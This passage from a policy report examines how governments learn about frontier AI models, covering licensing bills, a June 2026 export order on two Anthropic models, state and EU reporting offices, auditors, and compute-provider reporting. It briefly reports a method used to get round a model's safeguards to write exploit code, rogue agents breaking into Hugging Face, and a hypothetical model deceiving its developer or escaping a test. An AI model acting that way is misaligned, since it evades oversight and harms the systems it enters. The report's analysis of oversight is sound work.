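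Anderljung and colleagues made the fullest case for licensing two months after Altman's first testimony. Several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, though not every author endorsed every claim. They thought that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk, and that it would be justified only if there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation looked inadequate. Mythos Preview's success in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack is some evidence of possible large-scale harm. It is too early to judge whether other regulation is inadequate, because California's reporting law is less than a year old and New York's has not yet taken effect.

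In July 2023, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill to license companies instead of models. It would cover only "dominant" platforms, defined by user numbers and sales, and would require senior executives to certify every year that their company was complying.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a broader framework that September. As Guha and colleagues describe it, an independent body would license companies working on sophisticated general-purpose models or on AI for high-risk uses. Applicants would have to register their models, test them before release, manage risks and report incidents. The body could also audit applicants.

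Two years later, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and hand over code, training data or weights on request. A developer that didn't cooperate could not deploy its model, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day if it did. The bill sets no score that a model must reach, so it would give the government most of the information it would get from licensing without officials having to decide first what counts as safe.

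The MONITOR Act comes closest to a full release licence among the bills before Congress in December 2026. Anthropic wants a weaker rule that would let the government block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in law. Developers could then release a model unless officials objected, so officials would still need another way to learn about it in time to object.

### Licensing compared with the alternatives

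Guha and colleagues, a group of mostly Stanford lawyers and computer scientists, compared licensing with disclosure, registration and auditing. They asked whether the technology and the agencies that exist could make each one work. (One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also co-wrote the 2023 proposal for a national registry, and Anthropic has since announced that he is joining the company.)

| Tool | What the developer must do | When it is most useful | Main difficulties |
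|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Give information to the public or others | When people can use the information in their own decisions | Some of the information may be impossible to collect, and agencies need experts to verify the rest |
| Registration | File information with the government | When officials have a decision to make with it | The criteria may not match the risk, and developers may evade them |
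| Licensing | Get permission | When information alone is not enough protection | Officials need standards, staff and a way to handle updates, and large firms may benefit |
| Auditing | Let someone check its claims or compliance | When auditors have uniform standards to apply | Auditors must stay independent, and good audits are expensive |

They find that licensing has all the technical problems of registration and several more. They also warn that a licence for AI may not address the danger people are worried about. By browsing Wikipedia, they found pointers on creating a pandemic that were much like those chatbots had given students in a widely reported exercise. They suggest that governments might reduce the risk of bioweapons more by controlling laboratories and materials.

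That comparison used chatbots from 2023, so it is a poor guide to the models of 2026. The argument is also weaker for hacking, because hackers don't need a laboratory or supplies that a government could control instead.

### Who would judge the applications, and by what test

A licensing office needs people who can tell a good application from a bad one. The number of applications might be manageable if the rule covered only the largest models. Kumar and Manning forecast 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, or just under two new ones a month from April 2025, which is about the rate at which CAISI has been completing assessments. But refusing a licence requires stronger evidence than writing a report, because the developer may challenge the refusal in court.

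The office would also have to decide how large an update must be before the developer has to apply again, a question Guha and colleagues raise. The FDA, which had approved 950 medical devices containing AI by August 2024, has begun to let manufacturers describe some future updates in their first application. The approval covers those updates, but not use on a different group of patients. A frontier developer could likewise get advance approval for routine fixes and apply again if the model gained a dangerous ability. The developer would have to test each version to know whether it had gained one.

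The FDA can check whether a medical device detects the disease it is meant to detect. Guha and colleagues point out that pre-market tests work best when they resemble real use, as car crash tests do. This is harder to achieve for a general-purpose model, because nobody knows in advance everything people will do with it. AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, adds that even developers with full access to their models can't predict or eliminate the false statements those models make. It doubts that a government programme could certify a model as safe, and thinks a certificate would at best give the public a false sense of security.

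This is a good argument against a certificate of general safety, but a licence could cover much less. Officials could check whether the company protects the weights properly, or whether the safeguards hold up when experts try to get round them. For hacking, they could use a test like the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network. They would still have to decide how many of the 32 steps a model could complete and still pass, which no experiment can settle.

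*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to begin before the tests and staff are ready. The law would first set broad principles, such as a duty to develop models safely, and officials and outside experts would closely watch how companies followed them. Meanwhile, the government would urgently hire more experts, and it would probably write more specific rules as knowledge improved. This assumes that officials are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for it. That seems plausible for now, but a licence based on broad principles also gives officials a lot of discretion, so they could refuse a developer that had done everything it thought the law required.

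*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses "regulatory markets", in which governments license private firms to supervise developers. These firms could pay the salaries that AI experts expect. But if developers could choose their own supervisor, they would be tempted to pick a lenient one, so the government would still need enough experts to oversee the firms.

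### Delay and the advantage to large companies

Drug approval shows how long a review can take. Guha and colleagues cite a median of 2.8 years for FDA drug reviews between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for standard applications had fallen to 10.1 months, though researchers found that the agency may have saved time by relying on less evidence. If the developer in the example applied in June and waited ten months, it would release its model the following April instead of September, and by then its rivals might have a better one.

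A legislature could set a deadline, as De Mooy proposes for the current voluntary reviews, and let the developer release the model if officials miss it. The licence would then be a notice with a waiting period. That may be a sensible compromise, and it would bring in most of the same information, but it would give up the main protection that licensing offers.

Licensing can also protect large companies from competition. Guha and colleagues cite a study in which the median cost of bringing a new drug to market was $1.141 billion, and few start-ups can raise that much. They also warn that companies may capture the office that regulates them. In American health care, researchers have linked lobbying by doctors to a higher probability that a state licenses other health workers. AEI accepts that Altman was sincere in his first testimony, but notes that OpenAI could absorb the costs of a licence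 much more easily than a start-up could.

How much the application cost matters depends on where the law sets the threshold. The example model needs 50,000 chips for 45 days, or 54 million chip-hours, which would cost $108 million at $2 per chip-hour. A $2 million application would add less than 2%. If legislators lowered the threshold to cover efficient models like DeepSeek's V3, the same application could equal a large share of the training cost.

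Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller developers. To prevent regulatory capture, they propose rotating staff between roles and making officials wait before taking jobs with companies they had regulated. The Warren and Graham bill avoids burdening start-ups by requiring licenses only from dominant companies, but it would probably have missed OpenAI before the release of ChatGPT, when few people outside the industry had heard of it.

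### Open-weight models from abroad

If the United States refused a licence to an American company, a Chinese one could still publish the weights of a similar model, and Americans could download it the same day. Guha and colleagues expect licensing to be especially easy to evade from abroad, and think American demand would encourage foreign developers to try. They compare this with export controls on chips, after which Nvidia designed slower chips for China that fell just below the limit.

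A government could require a licence from any company that hosts or sells a foreign model on its territory. That would keep an unlicensed model out of most banks and hospitals, which want a supplier they can sue, but criminals could still run it on their own computers. Open-weight models have usually trailed the best closed ones, so refusing a licence could still give defenders a few months to fix their software before an equally capable model became available to everyone.

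Licensing open-weight models domestically also has a drawback. Guha and colleagues note that outsiders find many flaws because they can study a model freely. If a model never got a licence, fewer people would find its flaws, although fewer would be exposed to them.

### The export-control order of June 2026

The United States has no licensing law for AI models, but for 18 days in June 2026 it required a licence for two of them. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* calls this the first time the administration ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model.

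Anthropic received the order, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It covered all foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even by the company's foreign employees in the United States.

The directive took the form of an "is-informed" letter. Most export rules are public and apply to everybody, but in these letters the US Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something the public rules allow without one. The department has often used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). It had never used one to cut off all foreigners worldwide.

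Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

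Neither ground fits very well. In export law, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't name one. The second ground concerns particular countries, but the order also applied to users in Canada, where the customer that sued over it has employees. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access to controlled items, which suggests the bill's supporters thought the department didn't already have that power. Mayer Brown does accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

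The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. This turned out to be the method described in the Amazon report, which had been used to get the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited the flaw. Anthropic later found that all eight of the other models it tested could write the same exploit, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the method revealed a gap in the safeguards but no dangerous ability that the public didn't already have. Some people suspected another motive, because the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February. The government has not published evidence that would settle the question.

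On 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, along with certain trusted partners and their foreign staff, from the rule for Mythos 5. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and said the classifier blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time. It also blocked more coding requests that were harmless.

Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. "Now" presumably refers to the improved safeguards. The withdrawal left little for a court to strike down, but it is unclear what happened to the customer's lawsuit.

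The order was in force for 18 days, from 12 to 30 June. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives the same dates, and Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) also gives 18 days. De Mooy counts 19 because Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after two weeks.

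### Whether the power to stop a model brings knowledge

The order gave the government very little new information. From an export licence application, officials mainly learn who will receive a product and what they will use it for. An application could have revealed something about Anthropic's customers, but not much about the models, which CAISI had already helped to test.

The letter also placed no duty on anyone else, since it named only one company and two models. Another developer could have finished a more dangerous model the same week without having to tell anybody. A licensing law, by contrast, applies to every developer that meets its criteria, including those officials have never heard of.

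The government gained some knowledge afterwards through bargaining. When the order ended, Anthropic promised officials expanded early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. It also promised to tell them about significant ways around its safeguards, send them its misuse reports before publication, and assign staff to help government testers. A licensing law might have required much the same. But these promises cover only one company, which may end up deciding for itself which models qualify, and its future managers could drop them.

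The order could also reduce what the government learns, by making companies more careful about what they write down. Companies now know that a report of a hole in a product's safeguards can get the product taken off the market on a Friday evening, without a hearing. That gives a company more reason to report a hole in a rival's safeguards than in its own.

The department could make its export powers work more like a licensing system. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could publish a control listing the technical features that worry it, so that every developer would know which models it covered. A developer with a covered model would then have to apply before giving foreigners access, and officials would hear about models they hadn't known existed. But a company that let only its American staff use a model would still have no reason to apply.

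## Receiving, checking and sharing what is reported

Most offices that receive reports from AI developers are small or new. New York's DIGIT made its first full-time hire in September 2026, just over three months before the RAISE Act takes effect. Its staff will have to work out which reports are urgent, whether they are true, and who else needs to see them.

### Staff, money and workload

The new hire, Marc Gilman, is DIGIT's deputy director for the RAISE Act. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reports that Department of Financial Services staff with experience in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and that more full-time staff were due to join within months. Finance.ua's Russian-language news report *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ* puts the state's budget for carrying out the law at $10.4 million,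 which has to cover computer systems as well as salaries. The state had not said how big the office would become.

CAISI's $10 million a year is slightly less. Its acting director also heads its parent institute, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

In California, developers send their summaries of internal-use risk to the state's cybersecurity centre (described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). It is unclear how many people there read them. According to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Cal OES did not yet have an official reporting system in early 2026, only contact details on its website. A cybersecurity centre is a sensible place to send a report about hacking, but its staff would probably need outside help with a report about a model that can design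 a biological virus.

The EU AI Office is much larger, with around 125 staff in October 2026 (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). The Commission had announced 38 more staff in July. But the office also has to deal with sexually explicit images and fake photos (Associated Press, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, 2026). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, thinks the office is far too small for the risks.

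Nobody outside DIGIT knows yet how many companies will register in New York. If ten do, DIGIT will receive 40 summaries of internal-use risk a year, ten in the month after each quarter ends. Cal OES should get about as many. If Kumar and Manning's forecast is right and all the developers sell in Europe, the EU AI Office could receive about three notices a month, each followed for most models by a much longer Model Report. CAISI receives no compulsory reports, but has been assessing about two models a month.

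A few people can read 40 summaries a year. Incident reports are harder to plan for, because several can arrive in the same week and each may need an answer at once. New York also lets members of the public report suspected incidents. These reports could include a warning that the developer missed, but someone will have to find it among complaints about minor problems.

### Sorting the reports

Ziosi and colleagues studied how California should carry out SB 53. They list how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how the state handles AI risks for years. They also recommend that California make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the researchers now works at Cal OES, so the agency has some of this expertise.

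The law's reporting deadlines already separate some urgent incidents from the rest. A developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review's *Client Alert* (2026). Incidents with the 15-day deadline still differ widely. If a thief has copied a model's weights, officials may want to call federal investigators the same day, because nobody can get the copy back. If a model has deceived its developer to get round a safety control, there may be no emergency, but officials will want to know whether other companies have seen the same behaviour. It would make sense to deal first with incidents where someone can still limit the harm, and to keep the others together so that staff can look for patterns.

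In November 2026 a panel of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Officials would hear about incidents sooner but learn less, since a company may not know after two days how its model got out of a test or what it did next. A short first notice followed by a full report would solve most of this problem. The deadline runs from when a company "discovers" an incident, a term that SB 53 doesn't define, according to Mondaq, which advises companies to settle on a definition themselves.

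### Comparing a report with other evidence

In the earlier example, the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model finds in June that the model is very good at hacking, and releases it on 1 September. Under New York's standard schedule, the developer's summary for April to June is due on 30 July. Suppose the summary barely mentions hacking, but the public report in September describes a serious danger that testers found in June. DIGIT could then ask the developer about the contradiction.

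Both documents come from the company, though. If it made the same false claim in both, or never released the model, DIGIT would need evidence from another source. Government test results would be the best check, but CAISI no longer publishes its results, so DIGIT would have to ask for them. In Europe, a business that builds products on another company's model can complain to the AI Office if it thinks the developer has broken the AI Act. Such a business may know how the model behaves in practice, but it can't report on a model the developer hasn't released.

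A developer that lies to these offices can be fined:

| Where | What the law punishes | Who acts | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance, by large developers | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York, statements about safety | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the company's own framework, by large developers | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
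| New York, registration | False information that the company fails to correct | DIGIT | $1,000 a day |
| EU, answers to official requests | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

On 17 November, New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. The unit was still hiring at the time, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

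Her lawyers may find it hard to prove that a statement is false. If a company writes "our tests found no unacceptable risk", a court can check very little of that, and the state doesn't receive the test results behind the summary. The unit would probably need internal documents or an employee willing to talk. The EU rule is stronger because it explicitly covers incomplete answers. In the American states, an omission would count as a violation only if it made the rest of the statement misleading.

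### Outside auditors

An outside auditor can read the test results that a company doesn't send to the government. But the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The Associated Press notes that companies can also limit what an evaluator sees or stop using one.

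California Governor Gavin Newsom recently signed two laws on the independent assessment of AI systems (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity.

His panel goes further, recommending that California license auditors and withdraw the licence from any that lose their independence or technical expertise. It also recommends that the state consider assigning auditors to companies itself. The panel's four members included Gillian Hadfield, who had already written about licensing private firms to supervise developers.

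Having the state assign auditors would remove much of the pressure Saurous described, because an auditor that annoyed one company wouldn't lose its next job. However, few organisations can test a frontier model properly, and some of them already work with the companies, so the state would have few auditors to choose from. The panel also suggested a surcharge on audit fees to pay for a public computing service, but this could make the problem slightly worse by giving companies one more reason to prefer cheap audits.

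Other states are also moving toward outside audits. Illinois's SB 315 introduces them from 2028. In New York, a proposed second RAISE Act would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*).

There is no federal audit law, but the companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 promised to hire outside auditors. On 3 December administration officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX and set some dates, which CNA (2026) reports:

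- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It will also announce how it plans to introduce internal controls, including ones to stop models getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review how well it is keeping to the accord.

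The auditors could therefore start work a month before the standards exist. None of these dates is for a report to the government or the public. In November, the Associated Press found that the administration had not said how it would monitor the accord.

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked what role is left for government testers if companies hire their own evaluators. One role may be secret work, since CAISI can test models in classified facilities. Government testers could also repeat a few of each auditor's tests, which would show whether the audits were any good and would cost much less than repeating every test.

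### Official requests for information

The EU AI Office can demand more information than a developer chooses to file. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission order the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and any other information needed to show compliance. In each request, the Commission must state the legal basis, the purpose, the information it wants, the deadline and the possible fines. According to Mondaq, if the answers are inadequate, the office can run its own tests on the model under Article 92, order changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model in the EU. If a company builds a system on its own model, officials can also interview people and inspect premises.

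The office sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, less than four weeks after it gained the power to enforce them. In one set, it asked developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models on the market. The Commission didn't name the recipients. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published proper summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office, so much of this first round was about copyright.

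In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Both companies had told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before the public heard of them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They also supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Euronews report. Virkkunen listed the same subjects as in August, but it is unclear whether the requests were new or part of the August round.

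A company that volunteers documents decides what to include, but once it has received a formal request, it can be fined 3% of its turnover for leaving something out. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier says the rules have already made companies give information to regulators. He wouldn't say what they gave, so outsiders can't tell whether it was better than what companies had volunteered before.

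A company could still refuse to answer questions about a model in testing, because lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such models. Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, say the current rules don't cover them.

American officials can use more general laws to demand information from AI companies. On 14 October, the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report summarised by Bot Mutiny.

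### Lessons from other industries

A RAND Corporation study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), examined seven systems that the United States uses to get companies in other dangerous industries to follow security standards. The industries include nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The study identified four elements that the systems depend on. Where one or more was weak, fewer companies complied and there were more gaps in their security.

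The study was about protecting AI models from theft and tampering, but its four elements also fit the reporting rules fairly well:

| Element | California and New York | EU AI Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership and capacity | Small teams; New York's is still hiring | About 125 staff, with other duties too | A White House task force, with no published way of monitoring companies |
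| Requirements | Each large developer writes its own safety framework | Set by the Act, with more detail in the code of practice | Internal standards, due by 31 January 2027 |
| Verification | Mostly comparison with the company's other documents | Formal requests and the office's own tests | Auditors hired by the companies |
| Enforcement | Fines | Fines and restrictions on the model | None |

Judged this way, verification is the weakest part of the state laws. The EU has stronger legal powers, but its office may not have enough people to use them often.

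Mitch and colleagues describe one option for the most dangerous models, a system run by a new institute in the Commerce Department. It would combine quarterly risk reports with audits, inspections and protection for whistleblowers, and government experts would try to break into the companies' computers. A company that failed would first get a plan for correcting the problem and then face increasing penalties, and the institute could eventually suspend its operations.

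They expect this option to give the best security and compliance but cost the industry the most. They rate self-regulation with some government help worst on security and compliance, but least costly for companies. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, because nobody has tried the options on AI companies yet.

A third option is to require security standards only from developers that want to sell to the federal government. The White House could start doing this through its purchasing rules, without waiting for Congress to pass an AI law. The standards wouldn't apply to developers that don't want government contracts, and very strict standards would drive other developers away.

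### Keeping the filings secret

California exempts incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use and employees' reports from its public-records law, according to the text of the statute on Counsel Stack. Without such an exemption, a journalist, a rival company or a foreign intelligence service could request the files, so developers would write as little as possible in them.

An exemption doesn't protect the files from theft, and the offices' computers may be easier to break into than the companies'. Giving an office access to a model carries a similar risk. When OpenAI offered the European Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in May 2026, Politico asked whether the Commission was preparing safeguards. Regnier said only that it would take the necessary precautions, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*.

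If officials need to see the most sensitive details, they could read them at the developer's own offices and take away only their conclusions.

Secrecy also makes it hard to judge the officials. If nobody outside can read the filings, the public can't tell whether a company told the state the same thing it told its customers, or whether anyone acted on a warning. DIGIT must publish an annual report summarizing the incident reports it received, its observations on safety and any changes it wants to the law. This should help, although there are so few frontier developers that DIGIT may have to leave out a lot to avoid identifying them.

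Americans have been learning less about AI models from the federal government since mid-2026. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the president's June order on AI and cybersecurity. Some officials saw the instruction as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. CAISI continued to assess models for the government. In August, members of Congress were asking why its reports had stopped.

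The US government has removed or withheld some information about AI testing. The Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May but had removed the announcement from its website by 11 May, according to CNA's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director declined in November to release key documents about the voluntary testing framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit. The group had sued for the documents, and the two sides had reached an agreement in September.

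Testers have good reasons to keep some results secret. If CAISI found that a model could break into a common hospital system, publishing this before the hospitals had fixed it would help criminals. But this concern can be met by delaying or editing a report, and other testers publish useful results. The US road-safety agency publishes its crash-test data. UK AISI revealed how many steps of its simulated attack Claude Mythos Preview completed, so readers learned a good deal about the model without learning how to copy the attack.

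The public most needs an independent assessment when its only information comes from the developer. For example, it has only Anthropic's account of what CAISI thought of Fable 5's safeguards. A public CAISI report could confirm that account or show that the company had exaggerated, and it would let outside experts check whether CAISI's tests were hard enough.

### Sharing between governments

A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to New York but 15 days to report it to California. If DIGIT immediately forwarded the report to California, the state could learn of the incident 12 days before the developer's deadline for reporting it there.

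Cal OES may not be able to send a filing to New York, because the "appropriate state agencies" on California's list of recipients are probably California's own. Before sending a report to anyone, California's officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity.

*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Narayan thinks this is worthwhile because some of the worst risks may appear before a company releases a model. For example, most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on a research model that OpenAI had not released.

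The plan suits New York because DIGIT is part of the state's financial regulator. Using an existing platform would also be quicker than building a new one, and states with no frontier AI law could learn about dangers to their residents. But Cal OES is an emergency agency, so it may need special permission to join. A report that is confidential in New York could become public in a state whose records law has no exemption for it. New York would have to get a binding promise of confidentiality before sharing any report, and each new recipient would be another place from which reports could be stolen.

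States can also send their reports to the federal government, but they may not get much back. DIGIT receives a company's own account of the risks from its internal models, and CAISI sometimes tests such models before release. If they exchanged information, each could use the other's to look for mistakes. Politics makes this harder, because the governors of New York and California have both publicly attacked President Trump's approach to AI safety.

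California's list of recipients doesn't include foreign governments. If the Commission wanted to compare OpenAI's answers with what the company had told Cal OES, it probably couldn't get the file from California, but it could formally request a copy from OpenAI. If the file was relevant to OpenAI's duties under the AI Act, the company would risk a fine for refusing or sending an altered version.

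## Finding models and developers that nobody reported

Even if every developer obeys the law, officials will learn about some models late and never learn about others. Four hypothetical models, set in 2027 so that New York's law is in force, illustrate which ones.

- The large company's model takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Its American developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the staff use the model for ten weeks before its release.
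- The start-up's model takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Its developer, also American, has $100 million in revenue.
- The foreign open-weight model takes 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Its developer is outside the United States and the EU and publishes the weights for anyone to download.
- The retrained model is an upgrade of somebody else's published open-weight model, made with 10^24 FLOP of further training.

Both American developers also plan to sell their models in Europe. This is when each government should first hear of them:

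| Model | California | New York | EU | US voluntary process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company's | In a summary of internal-use risk, or at release | In a summary of internal-use risk, or at release | Before training or early in it | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model, if the company takes part |
| Start-up's | At release | At release | Before training or early in it | Only if the start-up and officials get in touch |
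| Foreign open-weight | Never | Never | Before training or early in it, if the developer complies | Never, though officials can download it after release |
| Retrained | Never | Never | Never, unless the Commission designates it | Never, though officials can download it if it is published |

The large company could train its model in about ten weeks on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If it estimates the total compute on the day training starts, it must notify the European Commission two weeks later. That is at least 18 weeks before the release.

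New York and California may not learn about the model until the company releases it. Under New York's standard schedule, the summary for January to March is due on 30 April. If staff start using the model on 4 January and the company releases it 70 days later, on 15 March, the release comes more than six weeks before the summary is due. If they start on 15 March, the release is on 24 May, 24 days after the summary is due. The summary comes first only if internal use begins in roughly the last 40 days of a quarter. California's timing is even less certain because the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a company choose a reasonable schedule other than every three months if it tells Cal OES in writing.

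The start-up's model is twice as large as the states' threshold, but the start-up only has to publish a page of product information at release. If it didn't, California's Attorney General could not seek a penalty under SB 53.

Letting people in the EU download a model counts as putting it on the EU market, so a foreign developer that does this must notify the Commission and appoint a representative in the EU. A developer that ignores one of these duties will probably ignore the other, leaving the Commission with nobody in the EU to fine.

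The retrained model falls outside the EU's compute rules whichever model it started from. Its maker becomes a provider only if the new training used more than a third of the original model's compute, which would require the original to have taken less than 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The combined total would then be less than 4 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the 10^25 threshold for notification.

### Reports by cloud and chip companies

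Companies that rent out computing power could tell officials about their largest customers, as Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed to the US government in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). The idea comes from banking, where banks must check who their customers are and report suspicious transactions. A cloud provider would check the identity of its largest customers, keep records of their use, and report any whose use exceeds a compute threshold, which the government would adjust over time. Unlike a company that has sold its chips, a cloud provider can also cut off a customer at any time.

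*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what a cloud provider could know about its customers' computing. Providers already record how many chips a customer uses, of what type and for how long, because they bill for them. From this they can calculate the most computation a customer could have done, without looking at its code or data. They would find it harder to tell whether the customer was training a new model or running a finished one.

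With the Commission's figures for the H100 and a price of $2 per chip-hour, the four models would need roughly the following:

| Model | Chip-hours | Cost | For example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company's | 169 million | $337 million | 100,000 chips for 70 days |
| Start-up's | 112 million | $225 million | 50,000 chips for 94 days |
| Foreign open-weight | 22 million | $45 million | 20,000 chips for 47 days |
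| Retrained | 560,000 | $1.1 million | 1,000 chips for 23 days |

Reports from cloud providers would help most with the start-up's model. A company with $100 million in revenue is unlikely to own 50,000 chips, so it would have to rent them, and the cloud provider could report the contract before training began. US officials would then learn of the model months before its release.

A large company may train in its own data centres, so there is no independent provider to report it. President Biden's 2023 order dealt with this by making companies report any very large computing cluster they owned, along with its location. A government could also ask chip makers which customers had bought chips on this scale. But sales records show only what a company could train. Chips last for years, and officials wouldn't know from the records which model they were being used for.

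Whether the US government would learn of a foreign model depends on where the chips are. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers and report any that trained a large model with possible uses in cyberattacks. The proposal relied partly on the Biden order, which is no longer in force. The rule would have covered a foreign developer renting from an American company, but not one using a data centre at home. Egan and Heim therefore wanted other countries to adopt similar schemes.

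The retrained model is too small for this method. A threshold low enough to catch it would also catch many universities, drug companies and other businesses that use AI chips for ordinary work.

Customers may object that Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to AI companies while selling rival products. But the providers already have the billing data, so reporting it to a government in confidence wouldn't tell them anything new about their competitors. Such reporting would be fairly cheap and wouldn't depend on the developer's honesty, but none of the laws in the first table requires it.

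### Employees who come forward

An employee can tell officials about a model at any stage, including the ten weeks when nobody outside the large company knows it exists. SB 53 protects some employees who do so. It bars a frontier developer from punishing a "covered employee" for giving information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to deal with the problem, and from using a contract to keep the employee quiet. The protection applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53.

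An employee who sues has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much stricter standard, that it would have punished the employee even without the disclosure. A court can also suspend the punishment during the case and make the company pay a winning employee's legal fees.

But the protection covers only the few employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who keeps the training chips running probably wouldn't qualify, and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of lawbreaking. The large company breaks no California law by using a new model for ten weeks without announcing it. Someone who told the state only that the model existed, without having seen anything dangerous or illegal, might therefore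 have no protection under either law.

The start-up's safety staff would have the same protection against retaliation as the large company's, but only large developers must give employees a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company. They must tell the employee every month what they have done about the concern, and share the reports with directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any director the employee has accused.

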